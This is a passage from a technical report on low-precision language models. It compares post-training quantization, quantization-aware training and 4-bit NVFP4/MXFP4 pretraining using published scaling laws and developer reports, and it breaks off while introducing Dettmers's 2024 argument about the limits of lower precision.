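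But in their own table, Qwen3-8B has a perplexity of only 14.4 without blocks, which should be the harder setting. Llama 3 8B rose to 16.8 without blocks, so Qwen3 lost less. Qwen3 also lost less on Wikipedia text and with GPTQ at 4 bits. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that better-trained models lose more.

Quantization losses could therefore have fallen for several reasons, with different consequences for further pretraining. One possible reason is that the models have unused capacity. This would be encouraging, because more tokens would still improve the original model, and the rounded weights could hold much of what it learned. Unused capacity is most plausible in the largest mixture-of-experts models, which were trained on about 20 tokens per total parameter or fewer. The best way to check is to train such a model for longer and measure how much its unquantized loss falls.

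The evidence is strongest for better quantization methods, because several groups have compared old and new methods on identical weights. Better methods let the quantized model keep more of what the original gains from extra data, though they don't change that gain or show whether a model is undertrained. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, a method that halves the quantization loss doubles the critical data size, or increases it 2.4 times if the formula uses Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of how quickly extra data stops helping.

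Larger models would lose less when quantized simply because developers have spent compute on parameters as well as tokens. Their results suggest that quantization does not seriously limit that kind of scaling, but they are little help in judging how far developers can overtrain small models. A dense model such as K2-Horizon 0.9B, with 5,700 training tokens per parameter, would be a much harder test of the 2024 laws than a trillion-parameter model.

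## Can training for low precision remove the loss?

Quantization-aware training (QAT) can remove most of the loss at 4 bits, probably even for small, heavily overtrained models. The developers of several large open models now use it. The remaining loss still grows slightly with the amount of training data, and it is much larger at 1 or 2 bits.

### How QAT works

During QAT, the training program keeps a precise copy of every weight, usually in 16 or 32 bits. Each training step then has four parts:

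1. The program rounds the precise weights to the low-precision grid, in the same way as the software that will later run the model.
2. The model predicts the next tokens with the rounded weights, and the program calculates the loss.
3. The program works out how a small change in each rounded weight would affect the loss. This is the gradient.
4. The optimizer uses the gradient to change the precise weights, and the next step rounds them again.

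Using the gradient in this way is an approximation. A tiny change in a precise weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and the model would learn nothing from it. The standard solution, the straight-through estimator, passes the gradient to the precise weight as if there were no rounding.

The weight of 0.31 from the earlier 4-bit example shows why the precise copy matters. With a step of 0.129, it rounds to 0.26. Suppose each update adds 0.005. The first two updates don't change the rounded value, but the third brings the precise weight to 0.325, past the midpoint between two grid points, and the rounded value jumps to 0.39. If the program kept only rounded weights, rounding would erase each update.

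Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the weights to values that the optimizer never tested. In quantization-aware training (QAT), the optimizer minimizes the loss of the rounded model. If rounding one weight raises the loss, the optimizer can move that weight to a neighboring grid point or adjust other weights to compensate.

In quantization-aware training (QAT), the weights adapt to one particular kind of rounding. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that turning off the rounding in a finished QAT model does not restore the quality of an ordinary model, and can even make the QAT model worse.

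### Robustness and lost capacity

Kumar and colleagues combined the effects of training in few bits and rounding afterwards in a single law. It uses the effective parameter count, N_eff, which is the size of the full-precision model that would do as well. For a model with N parameters whose weights have P_train bits during training,

N_eff = N · (1 - e^(-P_train/γ_w))

The constant γ_w measures how sensitive the weights are to low precision. If a developer then rounds the finished weights to P_post bits, the added loss is

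δ_PTQ = C_T · (D^γD / N_eff^γN) · e^(-P_post/γpost) · (1 - e^(-C_w·(P_train - P_post)))

Training in fewer bits makes the last factor smaller, because the model has already adapted to coarse weights. But it also lowers N_eff, and rounding does more damage to a model with fewer effective parameters.

The first effect is stronger in the group's data, partly because the exponent of N_eff is only 0.344. Suppose that training at 5 bits lowers the effective parameter count by 15 percent. On its own, this would raise the loss from later rounding to 4 bits by 6 percent. With C_w set to 1, as Kumar and colleagues do for illustration, the last factor cuts the same loss by 37 percent, so the combined effect is to make it about a third smaller.

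The law accounts for 90 percent of the variation in more than 1,000 measurements. The fit was much worse when the researchers used N instead of N_eff, which suggests that the weaker effect is real too. They also found that the loss rose quickly towards its full size once training and serving precision differed at all. To get most of the benefit, a developer therefore has to train at the precision the finished model will use.

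When the two precisions are equal, no further rounding takes place, so the last factor and δ_PTQ are zero by definition. The effect of low precision is then included in the model's ordinary loss, where A·N_eff^-α replaces A·N^-α. If 4-bit weights reduced the effective parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model to 80 percent of its actual count, this would increase the loss by 0.014 under Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

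This cost does not depend on the number of training tokens, so the law gives QAT models no critical data size.

### Does the remaining loss still grow with data?

Chen and colleagues tested this with 268 QAT runs. They trained dense models with 74 to 595 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens, rounding from the first step to the last, and compared them with 16-bit models. The difference in loss fitted this formula:

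δ = k · D^γD · (log₂ G)^γG / N^γN

G is the number of values that share a scale. The researchers fitted the constants separately for models with 4-bit weights, 4-bit activations or both:

| Values in 4 bits | k | γD | γN | γG | Average rise from 10 to 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.252 | 0.161 | 0.359 | 0.353 | 43% |
| Activations | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.182 | 0.981 | 12% |
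| Both | 0.158 | 0.075 | 0.219 | 0.778 | 22% |

The loss that remains after QAT grows with data, but far more slowly than the loss from PTQ. Under the 2024 laws, training on ten times as many tokens multiplies the loss from 4-bit PTQ by 3.2 to 4.5. For 4-bit weights, a law that ignored the amount of data, like Kumar and colleagues', had an average error of 19 percent against the measured QAT losses, compared with 5 percent for the new formula.

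The learning rate also seems to matter less for QAT than for PTQ. In a 145-million-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations, the loss from QAT barely changed when Chen and colleagues varied the rate from 0.0005 to 0.004.

Rounded activations caused more loss than rounded weights at every ratio of tokens to parameters in the group's comparison. With blocks of 32 values, activations caused 1.67 times as much loss as weights at 100 tokens per parameter and 1.20 times as much at 1,000. Much of the loss came from outliers in the input to the second matrix of each layer's feed-forward block. Keeping those values at 8 bits cut the total loss by 21 percent with blocks of 32 and by 43 percent with blocks of 256.

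*Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (Dremov, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) studies a different procedure, in which a model trains at full precision first and switches to QAT later. It reports 757 QAT experiments with 1-, 2-, 4- and 6-bit weights, mostly on models with 86 to 759 million parameters. The smallest model trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, about 16,000 per parameter, a higher ratio than for any commercial model discussed so far.

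Their law adds a penalty to the usual loss formula. With P for the number of bits, the fitted penalty is

δ = 0.43·2^(-1.41P) + 1091·2^(-1.21P) / (N^0.40 · S_qat^0.076) + 139·2^(-0.083P) / (N^0.21 · S_fp^0.48 · S_qat^0.19)

S_fp and S_qat are the token counts of the full-precision and QAT phases, each divided by the quantized model's size in bytes. The first term is a loss that no amount of training removes. The second shrinks as the QAT phase gets longer, and the third depends on the lengths of both phases.

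Dremov and colleagues rejected a penalty that keeps growing with data, because it would eventually make more training harmful. In their law, extra tokens in either phase always lower the quantized model's loss. Chen and colleagues' law does imply a critical data size, but for a model with 8 billion parameters and 4-bit weights in blocks of 128, that size is about 800 trillion tokens, more than 50 times what Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

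The measurements on small models also show no harm from longer training. In Dremov and colleagues' experiments, a model with 74 million parameters and 2-bit weights had a perplexity of 21.4 after 15 billion tokens, 19.5 after 70 billion and 18.7 after 324 billion, or about 4,400 tokens per parameter. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues' smallest model, which they rounded after training, had already become worse at low precision with fewer than 900 tokens per parameter.

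For Llama 3 8B, with its 15 trillion training tokens, the different laws and measurements give these losses from 4-bit weights:

| Method | Source of the figure | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PTQ | Ouyang and colleagues' law | 0.44 |
| PTQ with GPTQ | Measured | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| PTQ with AWQ | Measured | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| QAT for the whole run | Chen and colleagues' law | 0.02 |
| QAT after full-precision training | Dremov and colleagues' law | 0.01 |

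The two QAT figures are extrapolations to a model more than ten times as large as any used to fit the laws. If they are about right, QAT would bring Llama 3 8B well below 0.04 to 0.05, the level at which more training starts to harm the 4-bit version. Good PTQ already comes close to that level.

### How much of training should use rounded weights?

Earlier work had suggested using QAT for about 10 percent of training. Dremov and colleagues found that the best share of training rises with the amount of data. The model doesn't have time to adapt if the QAT phase is too short, but a phase that is too long means too much training on approximate gradients, which are noisier and biased.

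The best share depends mainly on S, the total number of training tokens divided by the size of the quantized model in bytes:

S = D / (N · P/8)

best share = e^(-6.73 / ln S)

This gives the following shares:

| Tokens per parameter | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 22% | 27% |
| 200 | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 44% | 47% | 50% |

The formula's predictions were off by 9 percentage points on average. The group's full loss law also includes model size, and for Llama 3 8B it gives a best share of about a third instead of 44 percent.

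At 4 bits, spending a suboptimal share of training on quantization-aware training (QAT) raises the loss only slightly. Dremov and colleagues trained a 2.2-billion-parameter model on 49 billion tokens and got the same perplexity, 11.515, whether QAT took 10 or 27 percent of the run. At 1 bit, raising the share from 10 to 38 percent lowered perplexity from 13.50 to 13.02. They estimate that in extreme 1-bit cases, training with the best share would reach the same loss with about half the compute.

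For Llama 3 8B, the full law predicts a 4-bit loss of 0.010 if QAT takes the best share of the tokens and 0.014 if it takes only 1 percent, which is still 150 billion tokens. This suggests that a fairly short QAT phase at the end gives most of the benefit. However, the law covers only ordinary pretraining text, and developers often use QAT in later stages with very different data.

QAT also adds little compute. Dremov and colleagues measured no significant slowdown from the extra rounding when the software compiled it efficiently.

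Changing the learning rate schedule offers a further saving. Developers normally end the full-precision phase with a cooldown, then raise the learning rate again for QAT, but rounding erases many of the small adjustments made during the cooldown. Dremov and colleagues instead started QAT while the learning rate was still high and ran a single cooldown with rounded weights. For an 816-million-parameter model trained on 282 billion tokens, this lowered the 4-bit perplexity from 11.07 to 11.02, an improvement worth about 13 percent of the training tokens. The combined schedule helped in every 4-bit and 6-bit test, but results at 1 and 2 bits were mixed.

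### What developers do

Developers of large mixture-of-experts models have mostly applied QAT to the experts. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which use MXFP4, only the routed experts are in 4 bits, according to *InfiX-V1* (2026). The model chooses these experts separately for each token, and they account for most of the memory traffic when it generates text. InfiX-V1 also quantizes only its routed experts and keeps everything else, including the activations, at 16 bits.

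Moonshot and DeepSeek both introduced QAT after pretraining:

| Model | Parts in 4 bits | Other parts | Start of QAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Expert weights, in INT4 | Activations and other weights in higher precision | Post-training |
| Kimi K3 | Expert weights, in MXFP4 | Activations in 8 bits, other weights in higher precision | First stage of post-training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Expert weights and part of the attention mechanism, in MXFP4 | Most other weights in FP8 | Post-training |

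Moonshot AI says in the model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking* that it used QAT because quantization often harms long reasoning, and it credits QAT with a "lossless" doubling of generation speed. But all the benchmark results on the card come from the INT4 model, so the card has no higher-precision results to compare them with.

Moonshot AI changed both the format and the treatment of activations for its next major model, Kimi K3. According to the announcement, it chose MXFP4 weights with 8-bit activations for broad hardware compatibility. It kept the attention layers, the shared experts and the routers, which assign tokens to experts, in higher precision. The announcement reports no figure for the loss.

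DeepSeek released the V4 base models in FP8 and the final models with FP4 experts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the training program rounds 32-bit master weights to FP4 and then converts them to FP8 for the calculation. The second conversion loses nothing because FP8 has two more exponent bits than FP4, enough to absorb the separate scales of the small FP4 blocks as long as those scales don't differ too much. DeepSeek checked that the scales met this condition, so it could add QAT without changing its FP8 training software.

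DeepSeek also used FP4 in the component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. Reducing the resulting scores from 32 to 16 bits doubled the speed of the selection step and preserved 99.7 percent of the selected entries. That percentage is the only quality figure in the report's account of QAT, and it does not measure how FP4 experts affect the model's answers.

These cases show that QAT works at a trillion parameters, but not how much loss it prevented. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2 trained on about 20 tokens or fewer per total parameter, and PTQ causes little loss in models with such low ratios. Measuring the benefit would require a developer to finish training the same model with and without QAT, then compare the two versions at 4 bits. The scaling laws can't be used to estimate it instead, because both groups fitted them to dense models.

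QAT also helps in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many trial answers and learns from their scores. *InfiX-V1* notes that writing these answers accounts for most of the cost, and that a 4-bit model writes them faster. If the model learned at 16 bits but wrote its answers at 4, the two versions would give different probabilities to the same words, which would make the updates less accurate. QAT reduces this mismatch. DeepSeek also generates its trial answers with the real FP4 weights. The research group LMSYS (2026) built an open INT4 version of this approach, inspired by Kimi K2 Thinking. QAT can therefore reduce the cost of this training stage as well as the cost of serving.

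### What QAT leaves unsolved

QAT has to happen before the developer releases the model, and it ties the model to one number format. casperhansen's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-INT4-RTN* says that *Kimi K2 Thinking* uses INT4 with one scale for every 32 weights. But NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have circuits for 4-bit floating point and not for INT4, and *INT4 vs FP4* points out that converting Kimi's weights from INT4 to 4-bit floating point is another round of PTQ.

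The loss from such a conversion can be small. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* is a later INT4 model from Moonshot that was converted to MXFP4 by plain rounding. It scored 89.05 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 89.62 percent for the original. The conversion also rounded the activations to 4 bits, so the change of weight format may have caused only part of the drop.

People who download a model trained without QAT can train it further themselves, but this takes far more compute than PTQ, so the 2024 finding still matters most to them.

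Very low precision is also difficult for developers who plan for QAT from the start. Dremov and colleagues calculated how many tokens a model could train on before QAT left its perplexity more than 0.5 percent above that of a full-precision model. The second column below gives the first term of their penalty, which more training cannot remove:

| Bits per weight | Permanent loss | Token limit, 0.5 billion parameters | Token limit, 16 billion parameters |
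|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | None meets the target | 80 billion |
| 2 | 0.06 | None meets the target | 212 billion |
| 3 | 0.02 | None meets the target | 633 billion |
| 4 | 0.009 | 84 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| 5 | 0.003 | 1.1 trillion | Over 100 trillion |
| 6 | 0.001 | Over 100 trillion | Over 100 trillion |

The figures for 16 billion parameters are extrapolations from much smaller models. At 4 bits, both limits are about 170 tokens per parameter, so a typical overtrained model would exceed them. The 4-bit loss stays small past the limit, though. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the law predicts that it is about 0.01 with either 15 trillion or 100 trillion training tokens. A developer could avoid even that by using one or two more bits.

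At 1 or 2 bits, the permanent loss is much larger, but each parameter takes less memory, so a developer can use more of them. For a fixed amount of memory, Dremov and colleagues found that the best precision falls as training compute grows. The 2024 PTQ laws imply the opposite for heavily overtrained models. With QAT, once a small model has learned most of what it can hold, a larger one with coarser weights may make better use of the same memory. The group's experiments broadly support this, but only for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

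## How few bits can pretraining itself use?

Developers can now do most of the arithmetic of pretraining in 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that the company pretrained this way on 20 trillion tokens. In short comparisons, its loss was within about 0.4 percent of 16-bit training. Four bits may not remain the best choice for larger training runs, because part of the error may not shrink as models and datasets grow.

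Unlike QAT, low-precision training saves training compute, because it rounds both inputs of each matrix multiplication.

### Effective parameters and the best precision

When the weights, activations and attention values all have P bits, Kumar and colleagues' effective parameter count becomes

N_eff = N · (1 - e^(-P/γ))^3

The cube has one factor for each of the three parts, all with the same average sensitivity, γ. To check that the effects multiply, the group varied the precision of one part at a time, then of several together. Constants fitted to the single-part runs predicted the combined runs about as well as constants fitted directly to the combined runs.

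Training compute in this model is (6/16)·NDP, so a developer can spend a budget on parameters, tokens or bits. Writing N in terms of N_eff gives

compute = (6/16) · N_eff · D · P / (1 - e^(-P/γ))^3

The loss depends only on N_eff and D, so the best precision is the one that minimizes P / (1 - e^(-P/γ))^3, the compute needed per effective parameter. This expression does not depend on the compute budget, so a developer with 1,000 times as much compute should use more parameters and tokens but the same number of bits.

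Kumar and colleagues put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits. The table applies their fitted constants to models that all train on 16 billion tokens with the same compute. It uses the separate constants for the three parts, including the offsets that the printed formula leaves out:

| Bits | Parameters | Share that is effective | Effective parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 220 million | 100% | 220 million | 3.23 |
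| 16 | 440 million | 99% | 437 million | 3.14 |
| 8 | 880 million | 83% | 728 million | 3.09 |
| 7 | 1.01 billion | 74% | 745 million | 3.09 |
| 6 | 1.17 billion | 61% | 717 million | 3.09 |
| 4 | 1.76 billion | 19% | 336 million | 3.17 |

Pretraining at 8 bits instead of 16 allows twice as many parameters, which lose only a sixth of their effectiveness. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the number of parameters again, but they lose four fifths of their effectiveness. The choice of precision makes little difference between 6 and 8 bits.

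The group trained a set of models like these, from 220 million parameters in 32-bit floating point to about 1.7 billion in 4-bit floating point. The loss was lowest near 7 to 8 bits, as predicted. Overall, losses were slightly lower than predicted, and the law fitted least well at 4 bits.

The best precision does depend on the compute budget if the developer fixes the model's size in advance, as Meta did with the three sizes of Llama 3. Extra compute can then go only to more tokens or higher precision. Each further token lowers the loss by less, so at some point it is better to raise the precision, which increases the model's effective parameter count. The best precision rises roughly with the logarithm of D/N, the ratio of training tokens to parameters. For 15 trillion tokens, the group's constants give about 8 bits for a model with 405 billion parameters, 10 or 11 bits for 70 billion, and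 13 or 14 bits for 8 billion.

### What the 2024 experiments left out

Kumar and colleagues simulated low precision by rounding the numbers in software while the chips still multiplied them in a higher precision, so the experiments measured the effect on loss but not the time saved. They also rounded numbers only in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes about two thirds of training compute. A developer who wants the full savings has to round the gradients too, which adds another source of error.

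Other choices made 4 bits look worse than it needs to. The group fitted the law to integer formats and used one scale for all the activations in a matrix, which left them exposed to outliers. According to the fitted constants, activations suffer by far the most at 4 bits. Rounding only the activations leaves a third of the parameters effective, compared with 70 percent when only the weights are rounded. MXFP4 and NVFP4 address this problem by giving each small block of values its own scale.

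A formula of the same shape fitted well in a separate set of 140 runs with floating-point weights. But the 4-bit format in those runs had no mantissa bit, so it could represent only powers of two. MXFP4 and NVFP4 have one mantissa bit, which adds values such as 1.5 and 3.

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (Sun et al., 2025), which also predicted a critical data size for low-precision training, treats exponent and mantissa bits separately and finds that exponent bits help slightly more. In its law, the best precision rises with the compute budget but stays between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of budgets. Under both laws 16 bits is wasteful, but they differ on whether larger budgets require more bits.

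### How 4-bit pretraining works

Training in 8 bits had succeeded at large scale by the end of 2024. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens with most matrix multiplications in FP8. Each group of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights had its own scaling factor. In the company's tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

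NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) took the next step, with a 12-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens. In each training step, a layer needs one multiplication to compute its outputs and two to compute gradients. NVIDIA did all three in NVFP4 for most layers, and used four techniques to keep training stable:

- The first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks stayed in 16 bits, which is 16 percent of the linear layers. Training diverged, meaning that the loss began to climb, when every linear layer was in 4 bits.
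- Random rotations spread out the outliers in the inputs to the multiplication that produces the weight gradients.
- Each 16-by-16 block of weights shared one scale. The forward pass reads the weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass along its columns, and square blocks give both passes the same rounded weights.
- Gradients used stochastic rounding. A value of 0.3 between the grid points 0 and 0.5 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 60 percent and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.3. Ordinary rounding would always give 0.5, and such errors can add up over many steps.

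Much of the rest also stayed in higher precision, including the embeddings, the output layer, normalization and the core attention calculation. The high-precision copy of the weights, the weight gradients and the optimizer state used 32 bits. "4-bit pretraining" therefore refers only to the inputs to most of the large matrix multiplications.

NVIDIA compared the 4-bit model with one trained in FP8. The 4-bit model's validation loss was less than 1 percent higher while the learning rate was constant, and slightly over 1.5 percent higher after the rate fell. Benchmark scores differed little. On MMLU-Pro, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 and the 8-bit model 62.62. The 4-bit model scored slightly higher in mathematics, at 86.9 to 86.2, but lower in programming, at 56.7 to 59.5. NVIDIA suspects the programming gap is partly noise.

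The choice of 4-bit format matters too. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion tokens, the loss was higher than with 16-bit training by about 1.5 percent for NVFP4 and 2.5 percent for MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. One reason is that MXFP4's scales must be powers of two. If the largest value in a block is just over 3, no available scale maps it to 6, the top of the 4-bit range. The next larger scale leaves it near 3, so the grid points 4 and 6 go unused. NVFP4's scales have fractional steps, so they fit the block more closely.

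NVIDIA's GB200 chips multiply 4-bit numbers at four times the speed of 16-bit ones, and its GB300 chips at six times. Both multiply 8-bit numbers at twice the 16-bit speed. Keeping some linear layers in 16 bits reduces the gain. If those layers account for 15 percent of the linear-layer work, all the linear layers together run 2.8 times as fast on a GB200 as they would in 16 bits, and 3.4 times as fast on a GB300. The attention calculation and communication between chips reduce the overall speedup further. The paper focuses on accuracy and does not report any saving in training time.

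### From experiments to production models

NVIDIA used the method for full-scale products within a year. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA later used this model as the starting point for the one in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. NVIDIA kept the last 15 percent of Ultra's layers, the attention projections and several other parts in higher precision.

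Training a second copy of Ultra in 16 bits would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA took checkpoints from the 4-bit run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched all the calculations to 16 bits, and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. At the start of these 16-bit branches, the 4-bit run's loss was 0.25 to 0.28 percent higher than theirs. By the end, the difference was about 0.33 percent for the first two branches and 0.03 percent for the third, where training was becoming unstable in both precisions.

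These gaps are much smaller than the 1.5 percent gap in the 2025 experiment, but they are not directly comparable. A branch shows how much a model recovers in a short time, not how good it would have been with 16-bit training from the beginning. The branches also didn't cover the end of the learning rate decay, when the gap widened in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model.

The finished base model scored 79.1 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 69.2 for the base version of Kimi K2. This shows that a developer can build a strong model with 4-bit pretraining. The gap is weak evidence about the effect of precision, however, because the models differ in size and data, and NVIDIA added synthetic questions modeled on the training portions of public benchmarks.

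Ultra's training diverged twice. The first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, came from low precision in summing gradients, not from the 4-bit multiplications. To speed up communication between chips, NVIDIA had started summing the output layer's gradients in BF16, a 16-bit format, instead of in 32 bits. BF16 has only seven mantissa bits, so its values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, and adding 0.003 to 1 leaves the sum unchanged. Some contributions to the gradient were small enough to be lost this way. Returning to 32-bit sums fixed the problem.

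The second divergence came at around 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA did not find its cause. Switching to 16 bits did not prevent it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause. Earlier training in 4 bits may still have left the model in a fragile state. NVIDIA went back to 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate immediately, and shortened the planned run to 20 trillion.

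Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, ran more controlled comparisons. They combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15 percent of the layers in 16 bits. The final training loss was less than 1.2 percent above that of 16-bit training for an 8-billion-parameter dense model, and less than 0.81 percent above it for a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters. With NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, these gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively. On most benchmarks, the two recipes' scores differed by no more than the scores from repeated runs of the same recipe.

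When the group rounded every layer to 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens, even with the improved recipe. The recipes' ranking also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Short experiments can therefore miss the failures that matter most in a long run.

Recipes are also still improving for smaller models. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports reducing the gap to 0.59 percent, from 0.94 percent with NVIDIA's recipe, in experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

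### Errors that more training may not remove

*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scaling law for MXFP4 training in which rounding the forward pass reduces the effective parameter count by a constant factor, and rounding the backward pass reduces the effective number of tokens by another. Under this law, a developer can make up for both penalties at any scale with the same percentage of extra parameters and data, so 4-bit training is worthwhile whenever the chips' speed-up is larger than the penalty.

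*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* adds errors that stay the same however large the model and dataset become:

L = (A·(ρ_N·N)^-α + B·(ρ_D·D)^-β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

Here ρ_N and ρ_D are the shares of parameters and tokens that remain effective, and ε_f and ε_b are the lasting errors from the forward and backward passes. The outer exponent γ lets the effects of model size and data interact, and is unrelated to the sensitivity γ in the formula for N_eff.

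An example with a single weight shows how rounding can cause an error that never goes away. Suppose the loss is (w - 0.25)² and the rounded weight must be a whole number. The best choice is 0, with a loss of 0.0625. As in QAT, the gradient is computed at the rounded weight and applied to the precise one. While the rounded weight is 0, the gradient pushes the precise weight up until it reaches 0.5 and rounds to 1. At 1, the gradient is three times as large and pushes the precise weight back down.

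The rounded weight therefore spends a quarter of its time at 1 and three quarters at 0, so the average loss is 0.1875. Training for more steps does not reduce this loss, and taking smaller steps does not change the pattern. In the backward pass, errors can persist if rounding consistently pushes the gradients in the wrong direction.

The researchers measured these terms in 375 runs of models with 280 to 910 million parameters, trained on 12.8 to 35.8 billion tokens. They also fitted the law to 84 published runs from *Quartet*, with models of 30 to 200 million parameters:

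| Format | Effective parameters, ρ_N | Lasting error, forward | Effective tokens, ρ_D | Lasting error, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 98 to 99% | 0.002 | 100% | Under 0.001 |
| NVFP4, best methods | 92% | 0.015 | 100% | 0.008 |
| MXFP4, *Quartet* runs | 77 to 80% | 0.034 to 0.040 | 95 to 97% | 0.008 to 0.010 |

NVFP4 keeps 92 percent of the parameters effective, while Kumar and colleagues' constants give 19 percent for 4-bit integers. The scaling laws behind these figures differ in form, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but better formats and smaller blocks have removed most of the loss of effective parameters that made 7 to 8 bits look best in 2024. If that loss were the only drawback, 4 bits would now be the better choice on chips that run 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit.

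The lasting errors for NVFP4 add up to about 0.023, or 0.02 more than for MXFP8. That is small today, but it becomes more expensive to offset as models improve. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss that scaling can still remove. The table gives the factor by which a developer would have to increase compute to make up for each kind of penalty:

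| Removable loss that remains | Training compute, in FLOPs | Factor to offset 8% fewer effective parameters | Factor to offset a lasting error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.09 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 5 × 10²³ | 1.09 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.09 | 4.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.09 | 28 |

Offsetting a constant-factor penalty takes the same 9 percent more compute at every scale. A lasting error takes proportionally more compute to offset as scale grows, and once only 0.02 of removable loss remains, no amount of compute can offset it. At some budget, the extra compute needed exceeds what 4-bit arithmetic saves, and 8 bits becomes the better choice. This is why the best precision rises with the budget under the law in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, contrary to Kumar and colleagues' result.

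The researchers assumed that MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit training and NVFP4 three times as fast. Under those assumptions, the best configuration switches to 8 bits in the forward pass at around 10²⁰ FLOPs and in both passes at around 5 × 10²², measured in equivalent 16-bit operations. A simpler comparison of all-NVFP4 with all-MXFP8 training, using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, puts the switch at about 7 × 10²². But if 4-bit arithmetic ran three times as fast as 8-bit, as the GB300's peak figures suggest, the switch would come at about 10²⁵. Ultra's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ in the same units, so under the law NVIDIA's choice of 4 bits could be right or wrong, depending on the real speed-up.

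### How strong is the evidence for a lasting error?

The forward term is well supported within the range of the experiments. The researchers fitted the law to some runs and used it to predict other runs that had larger models or more data. Leaving out the forward term tripled the average squared error of these predictions. Leaving out the backward term raised the error by only 9 percent and improved the predictions for some of the *Quartet* runs.

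The group's own experiments cover a narrow range, though, with the largest amount of data only 2.8 times the smallest. Over that range, an error that fell by a tenth with every tenfold increase in data would have changed by about 5 percent, which is hard to distinguish from no change. All the models also had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and their training ended long before the ranking of recipes in Agrusa and colleagues' comparison became stable.

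Ultra's branches provide some evidence at larger scale. The initial gap to 16-bit training barely changed between 5 and 16 trillion tokens, which is consistent with a lasting error. But the gap was 0.28 percent of a loss below 2, or less than 0.006, about a quarter of the gap expected from the small models. NVIDIA kept many sensitive layers in higher precision, which should reduce the error, and the short branches may have understated it. If the true error is about 0.005, offsetting it would take 14 percent more compute when 0.25 of removable loss remains and 40 percent more when 0.10 remains.

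Developers can also reduce the error by using higher precision for only some of the arithmetic and keeping the rest at 4 bits. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* recommends raising the precision of the forward pass first, because rounding there does more damage and the backward pass takes more of the compute. At the speeds the paper assumes, an 8-bit forward pass and a 4-bit backward pass would take 22 percent more compute than using 4 bits for both. The lasting error would fall from 0.023 to about 0.009.

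The placement of the higher-precision layers matters mainly in the backward pass. When half of the blocks used MXFP8 in that pass and the rest used NVFP4, 33 percent of the gap between the two formats remained if the MXFP8 blocks were the first and last ones, and 71 percent remained if they were the middle ones. In the forward pass, about half of the gap remained with either placement.

Another option is to raise precision near the end of training. NVIDIA switched its 12-billion-parameter model from 4 to 16 bits after 8.2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, just after the learning rate began to fall, and its loss caught up with the FP8 model's. Switching only the forward pass cut the loss gap from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, with about 6 percent of the total computation in 16 bits. Error that persists throughout 4-bit training may therefore be mostly recoverable at the end. The scaling law covers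 only runs with one precision setting, so its budgets for switching to 8 bits could be much too low for developers who raise precision late in a run.

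## Would the end of gains from lower precision end the growth of pretraining compute?

An end to gains from lower precision would slow the growth of pretraining compute but wouldn't stop it. Most of the growth has come from using more chips and running them for longer. Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth since 2018, and lower precision accounts for at most part of that quarter. Compute growth would slow much more if spending stopped growing.

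### Dettmers's argument

In November 2024, Dettmers responded to the study by Kumar and colleagues in a social media thread. He argued that most progress in AI had come from more compute, and that most of the extra compute had come from shortening numbers from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8. He took the study as evidence that these steps were ending. He predicted that data centers would keep growing for about two more years, and he called 4-bit training a lie.

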